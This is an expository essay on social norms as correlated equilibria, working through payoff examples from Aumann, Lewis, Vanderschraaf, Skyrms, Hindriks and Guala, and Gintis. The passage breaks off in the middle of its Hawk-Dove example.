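# Social norms as correlating devices: how shared signals and expectations settle a society on one equilibrium

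## Correlated equilibrium: how a shared signal coordinates choices

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, such as driving on the left or queuing in order of arrival. Neighbouring societies with similar problems often have different norms, and a norm can outlive everyone who was there when it began. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers an explanation for both. Many social situations have several stable patterns of behaviour. A norm leads people to expect one of these patterns, and anyone who expects the others to follow it does best by following it too.

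One family of theories compares a norm to a traffic light. The light gives each driver a signal without changing the cars or the road. Because the signals are correlated, a driver can infer from her own what the other drivers will probably do. The mathematician Robert Aumann worked out the general form of this idea in 1974, and game theorists now call it correlated equilibrium.

### Two drivers and no rule

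Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, one heading north and the other west, and each driver can stop or go. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) gives each outcome the following payoffs, which measure how well it suits each driver. The northbound driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Westbound stops | Westbound goes |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound stops | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Northbound goes | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

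Passing straight through is worth 2, stopping takes time and is worth 1, and a collision is worth 0 to both. In the technical sense, a game is a description like this of who acts, what each can do, and what each gets from every combination of actions. The table shows the underlying game, which is the crossing before anyone adds a light, a sign or a custom.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of independent choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Suppose the northbound driver goes and the westbound driver stops. The northbound driver gets 2 and would get 1 by stopping, while the westbound driver gets 1 and would get 0 by going. Each would do worse by deviating alone, so this is a strict equilibrium. The reverse, in which the westbound driver goes and the northbound driver stops, is also a strict equilibrium. Both drivers want to end up in one of the two, but they disagree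 about which, and the payoffs give them no basis for choosing between them. Equilibrium selection is the process by which people come to play one of several equilibria.

The crossing has one more Nash equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A player with a mixed strategy chooses at random, with fixed probabilities and independently of the other player. If each driver goes half the time, going yields 2 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1, and stopping also yields 1, so neither has a reason to change. This equilibrium is a poor one, because the cars collide one time in four and each driver averages no more than she would by always stopping. The philosopher Skyrms (2023) also points out in *Quasi-Conventions* that an equilibrium in which players really do randomise is never strict. A player randomises only among actions that give her the same average payoff, so she loses nothing by choosing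 one of them more often.

Real drivers have a rule, such as "give way to the car on your right". Which car is on the right has no effect on anyone's payoff, and matters only because both drivers can see it and know the rule. Lahno's other example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, though he prefers the wrestling and she prefers the cinema. The rule "wrestling on weekdays, cinema at weekends" settles where they meet. So does "always do what the man prefers", which is just as stable even if both of them see that it is unfair, because if he is at the wrestling, she would rather be there than alone at the cinema.

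### Aumann's definition

The day of the week and the car on the right are both correlating devices, things outside the underlying game that give each player a signal about what to do. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, trace the idea to the 1974 article in which Aumann added such devices to ordinary games, though Rosenthal was the first to use the name "correlated equilibrium", in the same year. The definition below follows Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, which also proves that players will play a correlated equilibrium if their rationality is common knowledge and they start from the same probabilities.

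Chance picks a combination of actions, one for each player, with probabilities that everyone knows. Each player then learns her own part of the combination and nothing else. She remains free to do something different: Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, describes the device as a trusted mediator who can recommend behaviour but cannot enforce it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player, whichever signal she has received, does best by following it as long as the others follow theirs. In symbols, for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that her signal may name and every alternative $b_i$,

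$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else, $p$ for the probability of each combination of signals, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The left side adds up what she gets by obeying her signal, over all the signals the others may have received. The right side adds up what she would get by switching to $b_i$ while the others obey. Both sides use the same probabilities because her switching does not change the others' signals. Dividing both sides by the total probability of the signal $a_i$ turns them into average payoffs, given what that signal reveals. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) gives both forms. The test applies once the player knows her signal, whereas a weaker notion, coarse correlated equilibrium, applies it only beforehand.

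Real signals, such as colours or weekdays, seldom name an action outright, but this does not change which patterns of behaviour are possible. As Forges and Ray explain, if people's responses to a signal form an equilibrium, a mediator could instead tell each player only the action she would have taken anyway, and following those instructions would also be an equilibrium, with the same pattern of behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the signals are independent, so that a player's own signal reveals nothing about anyone else's. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, and therefore has a correlated equilibrium.

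### Chicken, worked through

Correlation can do more than select among Nash equilibria. Aumann shows this with Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | Column player is aggressive | Column player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Row player is aggressive | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Row player yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Mutual yielding has the highest total payoff, 12, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 7 instead of 6 by not yielding. The two outcomes in which only one player yields are the Nash equilibria without randomising, and both are strict. Here are four ways of playing the game that treat the players alike, with the probability of each result and the average payoff to each player.

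| Way of playing | Clash | One aggressive, one yields | Both yield | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 14/3 (about 4.67) |
| Coin flip between the lopsided outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Equal chances for every outcome but the clash | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Both yield half the time, never a clash | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.25 |

For the mixed equilibrium, suppose the other player yields with probability $q$. Being aggressive pays $7q$ on average and yielding pays $6q + 2(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q = 2/3$, where each pays 14/3. (The figure of 4⅓ in Skyrms's paper is a misprint.)

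If both players watch the same coin, and heads means that one is aggressive while tails means that the other is, they never clash and each gets 7 or 2 with equal probability. Following the coin is strictly best for both. Yet the average of 4.5 is slightly lower than in the mixed equilibrium, where the players randomise independently, because the coin also rules out mutual yielding, which happens four times in nine in that equilibrium. A public signal like this can only switch between Nash equilibria, since everyone knows the whole combination of actions before acting and any other combination would tempt somebody to deviate.

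Aumann's device avoids this restriction by telling each player less. A third party randomly draws one of three cards, one for mutual yielding and one for each outcome in which only one player yields, and privately tells each player only her own action. A player who hears "aggressive" knows that the other has heard "yield", so obeying gives her 7 and yielding would give her 6. A player who hears "yield" doesn't know which of two cards was drawn. The other player is equally likely to yield or to be aggressive, so obeying gives her an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and aggression would give her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both signals are therefore worth following, and each player averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5, more than she would get from the mixed equilibrium or any even-handed lottery over the Nash equilibria.

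The gain depends on her not knowing which card was drawn. If she saw that the card called for mutual yielding, she would play aggressively and take the 7. She yields because the other player might be aggressive, so both players yield a third of the time even though mutual yielding is not itself an equilibrium.

Let $r$ be the probability of the card for mutual yielding, with the rest split evenly between the two lopsided cards. Each player's average payoff is $4.5 + 1.5r$, which rises with $r$. But a player who hears "yield" believes that the other will yield with probability $2r/(1+r)$, and by the calculation for the mixed equilibrium, she prefers aggression if that probability exceeds 2/3. Players will therefore follow the signal only if $r$ is at most 1/2. At $r = 1/2$, each player averages 5.25, but obeying and disobeying "yield" give the same expected payoff, 14/3, so the equilibrium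 is no longer strict.

In Chicken, each player still prefers the lopsided Nash equilibrium that gives her 7 to the device, which gives her 5. Aumann's original 1974 example, which Forges and Ray reproduce, has the same four outcomes as Chicken plus a third action for each player, with payoffs that stop the lopsided outcomes from being equilibria. The best of its three Nash equilibria pays each player 14/3, and the device with three equally likely signals still pays each player 5, so both prefer the device to every Nash equilibrium of the game.

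### A light that is red both ways

Lahno's traffic light has the same feature. In each cycle, the north-south road has green first and the east-west road second, and after each green both roads are briefly red. During these all-red phases, both drivers stop. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the crossing game, because a driver who knew that the other was stopping would go and get 2 instead of 1.

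Her own red light does not reveal this to her, however. It leaves open whether the other road has green or red. Let $g$ be the share of the cycle in which the other road has green, and let $r$ be the share in which both have red, counting both all-red phases. Given that she sees red, the chance that the other driver sees red too is $r/(g+r)$. Stopping pays 1 for certain. Going pays 2 if the other road is at red and 0 if it is at green. So stopping is best if

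$$1 \ge \frac{2r}{g+r}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g \ge r.$$

Stopping on red is worthwhile only if the all-red phases together last no longer than the other driver's green. Suppose each road has 30 seconds of green and there are two 3-second all-red phases. When a driver has a red light, there is a one in six chance that the other driver does too, so going would give her a third of a point on average. If each all-red phase lasted more than 15 seconds, she would do better to run the light. On green, she does best to go, since the other driver has red and will stop.

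The calculation assumes that the driver arrives at a random moment and learns nothing from watching the road. If she has waited long enough to learn the light's timing, the inequality must hold given what she knows. In Chicken, Aumann's device raises payoffs by mixing in an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, whereas the all-red phase lowers payoffs in the table, because both drivers get 1 when one of them could have had 2. The phase is justified because cars cannot stop instantly when a light changes, which the table leaves out.

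### What signals cannot do

The inequality also implies that no correlated equilibrium gives a strictly dominated action positive probability. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (2017) includes this standard result for games with two players and two actions. If $b_i$ strictly dominates $a_i$, then switching from $a_i$ to $b_i$ raises the player's payoff against every combination of the others' actions, so the right side of the inequality exceeds the left whenever the signal for $a_i$ has positive probability. A signal works by changing what a player believes about the others, so it cannot make an action worth taking if that action is worse under every possible belief.

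The most important case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Lahno's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting yields more whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so it strictly dominates cooperating. If the two meet only once, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves the same for games among very large populations: if one strategy is strictly dominant, every correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium consists of that strategy alone.

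Aumann illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays only 2 each and a lone defector gets 6. Two players who let a coin decide which of them defects and which cooperates would average 3 each. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 and could get 1 by defecting too, so she defects and the plan fails. Anyone who explains cooperation by a shared signal must therefore show that the people involved are not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps they care about more than the payoffs in the table, or perhaps they will meet again.

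A correlated equilibrium cannot include strictly dominated actions, but it may include weakly dominated ones, where another action is never worse and sometimes better. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes this and proposes a stricter notion that excludes them. Suppose a change that benefits two people goes ahead only if both ask for it, and asking has no downside. Staying silent can never help either of them, but if each expects the other to stay silent, neither gains by asking, so their silence is an equilibrium.

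Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the game. Suppose, as Lahno does, that after every round the two players continue with a fixed probability $\rho$, and that each adopts the strategy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of $3/(1-\rho)$. Defecting at once earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, or $5 + \rho/(1-\rho)$ in expectation. Cooperating earns at least as much if $\rho$ is at least 1/2, so two people who are more likely than not to meet again can sustain cooperation out of self-interest, provided each can see what the other did. But permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and there are endlessly many others, such as cooperating in alternate rounds or arrangements in which one player regularly gives more than the other. The folk theorem implies that if the players are patient enough, they can sustain practically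 any feasible division of the gains that leaves each of them with more than mutual defection would. Repetition therefore turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of equilibrium selection, like the one at the crossing but with far more candidates.

### Too many equilibria, some of them bad

Even without repetition, a game usually has infinitely many correlated equilibria. The inequality is linear in the probabilities, so if two devices pass the test, a lottery between them passes too. Any two different equilibria therefore have infinitely many others between them. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (2022) studies the shape of the full set, which is a polytope, a solid with flat sides. In Aumann's Chicken, a set of probabilities satisfies the four inequalities, and so is a correlated equilibrium, exactly when each lopsided outcome is at least twice as likely as the clash and at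 least half as likely as mutual yielding.

Aumann found that correlating players' choices cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in two-person games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Forges and Ray cite similar findings for standard models of competition. When firms with constant costs choose how much to produce for a market with linear demand, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. Here the actions, payoffs and information settle the outcome, whereas in Chicken they only narrow the possibilities.

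Passing the test also doesn't make a pattern desirable. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, use a Chicken game in which a clash gives both players 0, mutual yielding gives each 7, and the lopsided outcomes give 9 to the aggressive player and 3 to the one who yields. They describe a device that produces each lopsided outcome with probability 0.4 and the clash with probability 0.2. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other has heard "aggressive", and gets 3 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. A player who hears "aggressive" has a two-thirds chance of facing someone who yields, and so gets 6 on average by obeying and about 5.67 by yielding. Each player therefore does strictly better by following either signal. Yet one encounter in five ends in a clash, and each player averages 4.8. Their combined 9.6 is lower than the total in any Nash equilibrium of the game,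 which is 10.8 in the mixed equilibrium (5.4 each) and 12 in the lopsided ones. Among all correlated equilibria that give both players the same payoff, that payoff ranges from 4.5 to about 6.43.

A faulty traffic light that sometimes shows green in both directions would be an everyday counterpart. At Lahno's crossing, drivers should still go on green as long as the other road has red at least half the time that they see green. Even if they all know that the light causes accidents, no driver can do better by being the only one to ignore it.

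Duffy and Feltovich point out that whenever a mediator makes recommendations, there are also "babbling" equilibria, in which everyone disregards the signals and plays some Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. If no other driver pays attention to a traffic light, a driver gains nothing by paying attention to it. A working light, a faulty light and a light that everybody ignores can all be stable at the same crossing. According to Lahno, the correlated-equilibrium explanation takes as given that people expect one another to comply, and sociology or psychology has to explain why they expect compliance with one norm rather than another.

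## Vanderschraaf: conventions as correlated equilibria

In *Convention* (1969), published five years before Aumann's article, the philosopher David Lewis made people's expectations of one another part of the definition of a convention. His account and the work that followed it are still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf reworked the account using correlated equilibrium, to cover practices that Lewis's definition leaves out.

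### Lewis's definition

Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together for mutual benefit in more than one way. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. The regularity is a convention if these five conditions hold:

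1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. If at least all but one conform, everyone wants the last one to conform as well.
5. The same would be true of some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as this one.

The conditions must also be common knowledge: everyone knows that they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

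Driving on the right meets these conditions. If all the other drivers keep right, the last driver wants to keep right, and the others want her to. The fifth condition makes the convention arbitrary, since driving on the left would have worked equally well.

The fourth condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, which depends only on what a deviation does to the person who deviates. Lewis also considers everyone else, and as Skyrms reads him, a deviation by any one person must leave all of them worse off. This still allows some conflict of interest. When a telephone call is cut off, each caller would rather the other paid to ring back, but if the one who is supposed to ring doesn't, neither gets to talk.

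Lewis required common knowledge so that coordination based on false beliefs about each other would not count as a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store. Both go to the second floor, each believing that the other goes there mindlessly, like an automaton. They meet, but only because each is wrong about the other. Common knowledge rules out this mistake at every level, whereas correcting it at one level leaves room for it at the next. For example, Liz may know that Robert is thinking, yet believe that he takes her for an automaton.

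### What Vanderschraaf changed

In 1995, Vanderschraaf first defined a convention as a correlated equilibrium that meets a "public intentions criterion", meaning that each person wants the action she intends to take to be common knowledge. David Hume's eighteenth-century example of a convention, two men rowing a boat without having promised each other anything, meets this criterion because each rower wants the other to know when he is about to pull.

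Without a condition like this, the definition would be far too broad, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. A penalty taker and a goalkeeper may both randomise between left and right in equilibrium proportions, but hardly anyone would call that a convention. The criterion excludes this case because the penalty taker does not want the goalkeeper to know where she will shoot.

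The criterion also excludes Aumann's three-card device for Chicken. If a player who hears "yield" made her intention common knowledge, the other would be aggressive whatever he had heard, and she would get 2 instead of an average of 4, so she wants to keep it private. Even when both players follow a public coin, the one who has to yield would gain if the other wrongly expected her to be aggressive and yielded himself. The criterion suits the rowing boat, where neither rower gains from being misread, much better than it suits a contest.

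In 1998 Vanderschraaf proposed a wider definition that drops the criterion. It defines a convention as a strict correlated equilibrium in which two facts are common knowledge: each person has a decisive reason to do her part if she expects the others to do theirs, and some of them would have had a decisive reason to act otherwise if their expectations had been different. The three-card device meets this definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge confirms for a version of Chicken with different payoffs. The definition excludes mixed Nash equilibria because they are never strict. Skyrms notes that the game theorist Ken Binmore would drop the strictness requirement to include them.

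The 1998 definition sets no condition on how a deviation affects other people. In a lopsided equilibrium of Chicken, the player who yields would get 6 instead of 2 if the other yielded too. She therefore wants the other player to deviate, which Lewis's fourth condition forbids. But neither player can gain by deviating herself, so the pattern can be a convention for Vanderschraaf.

Property is the main example. Hume thought that people come to leave one another's possessions alone just as the rowers come to row together, through a sense of common interest and without a promise. Unlike the rowers, though, they have conflicting interests. Someone who finds a field occupied does best to keep off if the occupier will fight for it, but she would prefer that he left. Vanderschraaf used Hume's examples to argue against Lewis's restriction, and in *The Informal Game Theory in Hume's Account of Convention*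 (1998) he claims that most readers have missed how closely Hume anticipated game theory.

The economist Robert Sugden had already made a similar objection in 1986, using the rule "if you are in possession, fight; if not, give way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention illustrates the rule with a table in which each side gets half a point from a fight and nothing from giving way to a fighter. With those payoffs everyone should always fight, so the rule would not be an equilibrium. Sugden's argument works only if a fight is worse than giving way.

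Some useful arrangements fail the wider test. Hume also describes two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. If they face only one harvest together, the first farmer has nothing to gain by returning help he has already received, whatever he expects of the second. The second foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop. Mutual help therefore cannot be a convention in this case. Mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fails for a different reason. It is a strict equilibrium, but people would defect whatever they expected of each other.

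The two definitions also disagree about the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hare hunter doesn't care what the other hunter does, so hunting hares fails Lewis's fourth condition. Hunting stag then fails his fifth, because its only alternative is not a possible convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks this result is wrong for stag hunting. On Vanderschraaf's definition, either pattern can be a convention, since both are strict equilibria and each is an alternative to the other.

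Dropping the fourth condition weakens Lewis's argument that conventions tend to become norms. He argued that a person who breaks a convention goes against other people's preferences as well as her own, and that they will reproach her for it. In a contest over property, the owner does want others to keep off, so the argument still explains why people reproach a trespasser. But it cannot explain a duty on the owner to insist on his claim, because the others would prefer him to give it up. Conventions of partial conflict therefore need a further account of why people feel bound by them, at least for those who do worse under them.

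Vanderschraaf also keeps Lewis's requirement that people who follow a convention know of an alternative to it, which Tyler Burge criticised in 1975. Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He argued that this language is surely conventional, even though nobody there knows of an alternative. If so, the arbitrariness of a convention lies in the situation and its history, and people need not be aware of it.

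### Putting the signal inside the game

Lewis already discusses traffic lights in his book, and he treats "stop on red, go on green" as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. This casts some doubt on the claim that Vanderschraaf's concept is more general.

Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, illustrate this treatment with a fable about two peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze their cattle on opposite sides of a river. When the river dries up, either people can graze anywhere. For each piece of land, the payoffs are the same as at Lahno's crossing, with grazing in place of going and a fight in place of a collision. The dry riverbed doesn't affect these payoffs, but both peoples can see it. The Nuer can therefore adopt the strategy "graze north of the riverbed and keep off the south", and the Dinka can adopt the reverse. Adding these strategies gives a larger game. Half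 the contested land is assumed to lie on each side of the riverbed, and the Nuer's payoff is listed first.

| | Dinka always graze | Dinka never graze | Dinka graze only in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuer always graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Nuer never graze | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| Nuer graze only in the north | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If both peoples respect the riverbed as the border, each averages 1.5, and either would drop to 1 by always grazing or never grazing. Respecting the border is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, though not a Nash equilibrium of the original one. Any correlated equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium in the same way once we add the signals to the game and let people choose how to respond to them.

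So Lewis could describe the traffic light. But even in the enlarged game, his fourth condition still requires each party to want the others to conform. If the Nuer stopped grazing altogether, they would lose half a point and the Dinka would still average 1.5, so the Dinka have no reason to want the Nuer to conform. In Chicken, the player who yields would want the other to break the rule. Vanderschraaf therefore widens the class of conventions by allowing partial conflict, whether or not the game is enlarged, but his move from Nash to correlated equilibrium widens it only if the underlying game is held fixed.

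Skyrms thinks there is good reason to hold the game fixed. A mixed equilibrium can be redescribed as a pure one, in a game where people choose among randomising devices. If correlated equilibrium added nothing to Nash equilibrium because it is a Nash equilibrium of some other game, mixed strategies would add nothing to pure ones for the same reason.

Holding the game fixed also matters for comparing societies. A second valley might have the same cattle and payoffs but no riverbed, so that its herders take turns by the day of the week. If the signals are part of the game, the two valleys play different games, and their customs seem to differ because their situations do. We can instead hold the underlying game fixed and say that the valleys face the same problem but have inherited different correlating devices. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but only the second lets us ask how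 much the problem itself determines.

### From equilibrium to social practice

A correlated equilibrium might consist of separate secret instructions to each of a million people, which is very unlike a custom. *Correlated Equilibrium, Conformity, and Stereotyping in Social Groups* (Cartwright and Wooders, 2014) therefore divides a population into groups and proposes four conditions for an equilibrium that reflects social norms.

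- Within-group anonymity means that members of a group are interchangeable. In *Conformity, Equity and Correlated Equilibrium* (2008), the same economists spell this out as equal opportunities and equal payoffs.
- Group independence means that what one group does is not correlated with what another does.
- Homophily means that the members of a group have similar attributes.
- Predictable group behaviour is a form of stability after the fact: once people have seen how everyone acted, nobody wishes she had acted differently.

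Equilibria that meet the first three conditions exist very generally. Cartwright and Wooders show that equilibria meeting all four exist in games with many players. In a large group, overall behaviour is predictable even when each member's is not. If a thousand people each independently receive one of two signals with equal probability, about half will receive each signal, so seeing everybody's signals would tell a member little that she didn't already know. Aumann's three-card device is not stable in this way, because when both players yield, each will regret it.

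The conditions fit customs within a group better than rules between groups. Under the border convention, the Nuer graze a piece of land exactly when the Dinka do not, so if the two peoples count as separate groups, their convention violates group independence. The conditions also do not guarantee that people see one another accurately. Cartwright and Wooders also study stereotyped beliefs, the expectation that all members of a group will behave identically. In *Behavioral Properties of Correlated Equilibrium* (2008), they prove that someone who stereotypes others could not do better with correct beliefs, so she has no incentive to correct the stereotype, though society may not benefit from it.

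The philosophers Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, add a condition about people's minds. They use "institution" broadly, for conventions and norms as well as marriage and money. They argue that institutions are rules in equilibrium, so a rule that nobody has reason to follow is not an institution. In 2010, for example, France still had a law from 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers, but everyone had long forgotten it. On some American roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers go up to 75 and the police let them, so the limit people observe is closer to 75.

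An institution needs a rule as well as an equilibrium. Hindriks and Guala describe a woodland butterfly, *Pararge aegeria*, whose males compete for patches of sunlight where they can mate. When a male enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This is a correlated equilibrium, with prior occupation as the signal, and it closely resembles a human rule that land belongs to whoever settled it first. But the butterflies cannot use any other signal, whereas people can put their rule into words, teach it and replace it. Hindriks and Guala conclude that an institution requires a coordination problem, a correlating device and a symbolic representation of the strategies people follow.

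Vanderschraaf's definition also excludes the butterflies, since they have no common knowledge, but the two accounts differ on the stag hunt. Hindriks and Guala deny that hunting hares is an institution, because a hunter can do it without paying attention to what others do.

Hindriks and Guala's account also bears on the philosopher John Searle's view that institutions consist of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which create new kinds of fact. Take the rule "whoever first occupies a piece of land may use it". The word "property" lets us split this rule in two: land that a person occupies first is her property, and a person may use her property. Both versions permit exactly the same behaviour, although the second seems to create something new. For Hindriks and Guala, "property" is a convenient label for an equilibrium that could exist without the word.

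Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objects that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, and that behavioural outcomes are usually a poor basis for a definition. On that view, an ignored law might still be an institution, though an ineffective one. Hindriks himself wrote in 2021 that no theory had yet fully accounted for both the regularities in people's behaviour and the rules that prescribe it.

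### The yellow light

Vanderschraaf relaxed Lewis's definition of convention, and one might relax it further. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, people decide whether to follow the device before they see their signals. At that point, following it must be at least as good as any fixed action, but a person may regret her decision once she sees her signal. Skyrms calls such an arrangement a quasi-convention if following is strictly better beforehand. His example is a traffic light with a yellow phase, where a driver can go, proceed with caution or stop, and her payoff depends on what the driver on the other road does.

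| | Other driver goes | Other driver is cautious | Other driver stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| She is cautious | 1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| She stops | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The light shows her green one third of the time and yellow one sixth of the time, and in both cases the other driver has red. For the remaining half she has red, while the other driver has green or yellow in the same proportions. The law says to go on green, take care on yellow and stop on red. If both drivers obey, her average payoff is

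$$\tfrac{1}{3}(7) + \tfrac{1}{6}(6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = \tfrac{26}{6} \approx 4.33.$$

If she ignored the light and always went, she would meet a driver who was going a third of the time, a cautious one a sixth of the time and a stationary one half the time. Her average would be

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(7) = 4.$$

Always being cautious would yield about 3.68, and always stopping would yield 3 (Skyrms prints 2.67 by mistake, but this doesn't affect the argument). She would choose the law over any fixed action if she had to decide in advance.

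When she then sees yellow, she knows the other driver has red and will stop, so going is worth 7 and caution only 6. She goes, and so does everyone else in her position. Obeying the law is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

If the law breaks down and both drivers treat yellow as green, each goes half the time while the other stops. With these payoffs, each averages 4.5, more than under the law. This pattern is a strict correlated equilibrium, so it is also stable. As with the all-red phase at Lahno's crossing, the reasons for having a yellow light must be ones the table leaves out.

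Another example in Skyrms's paper makes a better case for quasi-conventions. Two people, Xena and Yvette, can contribute amounts $x$ and $y$ to a shared project. Xena's payoff is $x + 4y - (x+y)^2$, and Yvette's is the same with the roles reversed. In any Nash equilibrium their contributions add up to one half and their payoffs to 2. They could instead toss a coin to decide which of them contributes 1 while the other contributes nothing. The contributor then gets 0 and the other gets 3, an average of 1.5 each. Before the toss, neither can improve on 1.5 by settling on a fixed contribution, though here the best fixed contribution does equally well. After the toss, the person chosen to contribute can raise her payoff from 0 to 0.25 by contributing one half instead of 1.

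Skyrms calls this difficulty the "strains of commitment", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. It arises in any lottery for an unpleasant job. The mice in the fable all want somebody to hang a bell on the cat, and may all agree to draw lots, but the mouse who loses can still refuse. Some philosophers, notably Edward McClennen, hold that a rational person sticks to a good plan even when it requires a sacrifice, though McClennen admits that actual people often do not. Software agents avoid the difficulty if their programmers make them follow the device.

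Skyrms assumes that people in human societies are at least roughly rational and keep a commitment only when doing so serves their ends, which may include honour. Then somebody has a reason to leave a quasi-convention that isn't also a correlated equilibrium as soon as the signals arrive, whereas everyone has a reason to stay in a strict correlated equilibrium. He concludes that Vanderschraaf's definition is right. Quasi-conventions can still survive inside a larger convention, such as a norm of honouring the results of lotteries, but then the larger convention keeps them stable. The argument is convincing about stability if one accepts that conventions have to sustain themselves. It would not persuade McClennen, and the few experiments on coarse correlated equilibria are consistent with Skyrms's conclusion but don't settle it.

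### Where the signal comes from

Stability after the signal arrives does not explain why people follow that signal and not another. Guala and Hindriks's table gives each people only one way of using the riverbed, but the Nuer could also graze only in the south and the Dinka only in the north. Both would again average 1.5, and neither could gain by deviating. The Nuer keep to the north because they were there before the river dried up, which makes that arrangement salient, or obvious to everybody. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, also relied on salience, but Guala and Hindriks point out that game theory has no account of which correlations people notice, and they leave the question to history, psychology and biology. Vanderschraaf had already conceded in 1995 that definitions like his and Lewis's help to explain why a convention lasts, but that explaining how one arises takes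 a theory of equilibrium selection, which Lewis's work does not provide.

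## Gintis: norms as correlating devices for rational players

The economist Herbert Gintis used correlated equilibrium to explain why rational people would follow a norm, whereas Vanderschraaf used it to define conventions. Gintis made the argument first in his book *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) and then in an article adapted from it, *Social norms as choreography* (2010). Lewis, Sugden, Binmore and others had treated a norm as a way of picking one Nash equilibrium when a game has several. Gintis thinks this covers only some norms. He compares a norm to a choreographer, an extra player who acts as a correlating device by observing some fact about the world, such as the time of day, and telling each of the others what to do.

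Gintis prefers this account for two reasons. He considers the conditions under which rational people play a Nash equilibrium "generally complex and implausible", whereas a theorem by Aumann gives simpler conditions under which they play a correlated equilibrium. He also wants to explain why people often follow a norm for moral reasons, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. He attributes this to people having information that isn't reflected in the norm.

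The same game can have many choreographers. Gintis imagines a town with a grid of streets. When traffic is light, a rule that the first car to reach a crossing goes first is enough. With more cars, the town might give priority to north-south traffic, and with more still it might install lights, which could stay green longer for the busier road. Each rule makes traffic flow differently, though the problem at each crossing stays the same.

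### Territory and order of arrival

Gintis's main example is a contest over territory, the Hawk-Dove game. Two people want the same piece of land, and each can fight or retreat. Suppose the land is worth 4 and an injury is worth −6. If only one fights, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both retreat, they get 2 each. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the land or be injured, so each gets (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average.

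Suppose first that nothing distinguishes the two people, so neither can base her choice on which of them she is. Then the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is mixed. If the other person fights with probability $a$, fighting yields $-a + 4(1-a)$ on average and retreating yields $2(1-a)$. These are equal at $a = 2/3$, where each person expects a payoff of 2/3. Both fight in four encounters out of nine, and the average loss from injuries equals two thirds of the value of the land. Less dangerous fights would leave both worse off because they would fight more often. If an injury reduced the injured person's payoff by only 4.4, each would fight ten times out of eleven and expect a payoff of about 0.18.

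Now suppose both people can see who arrived first, and there is a rule that whoever arrives first fights and the latecomer retreats. Each person is equally likely to be first. The table gives a person's average payoff from each strategy, depending on what the other person does.

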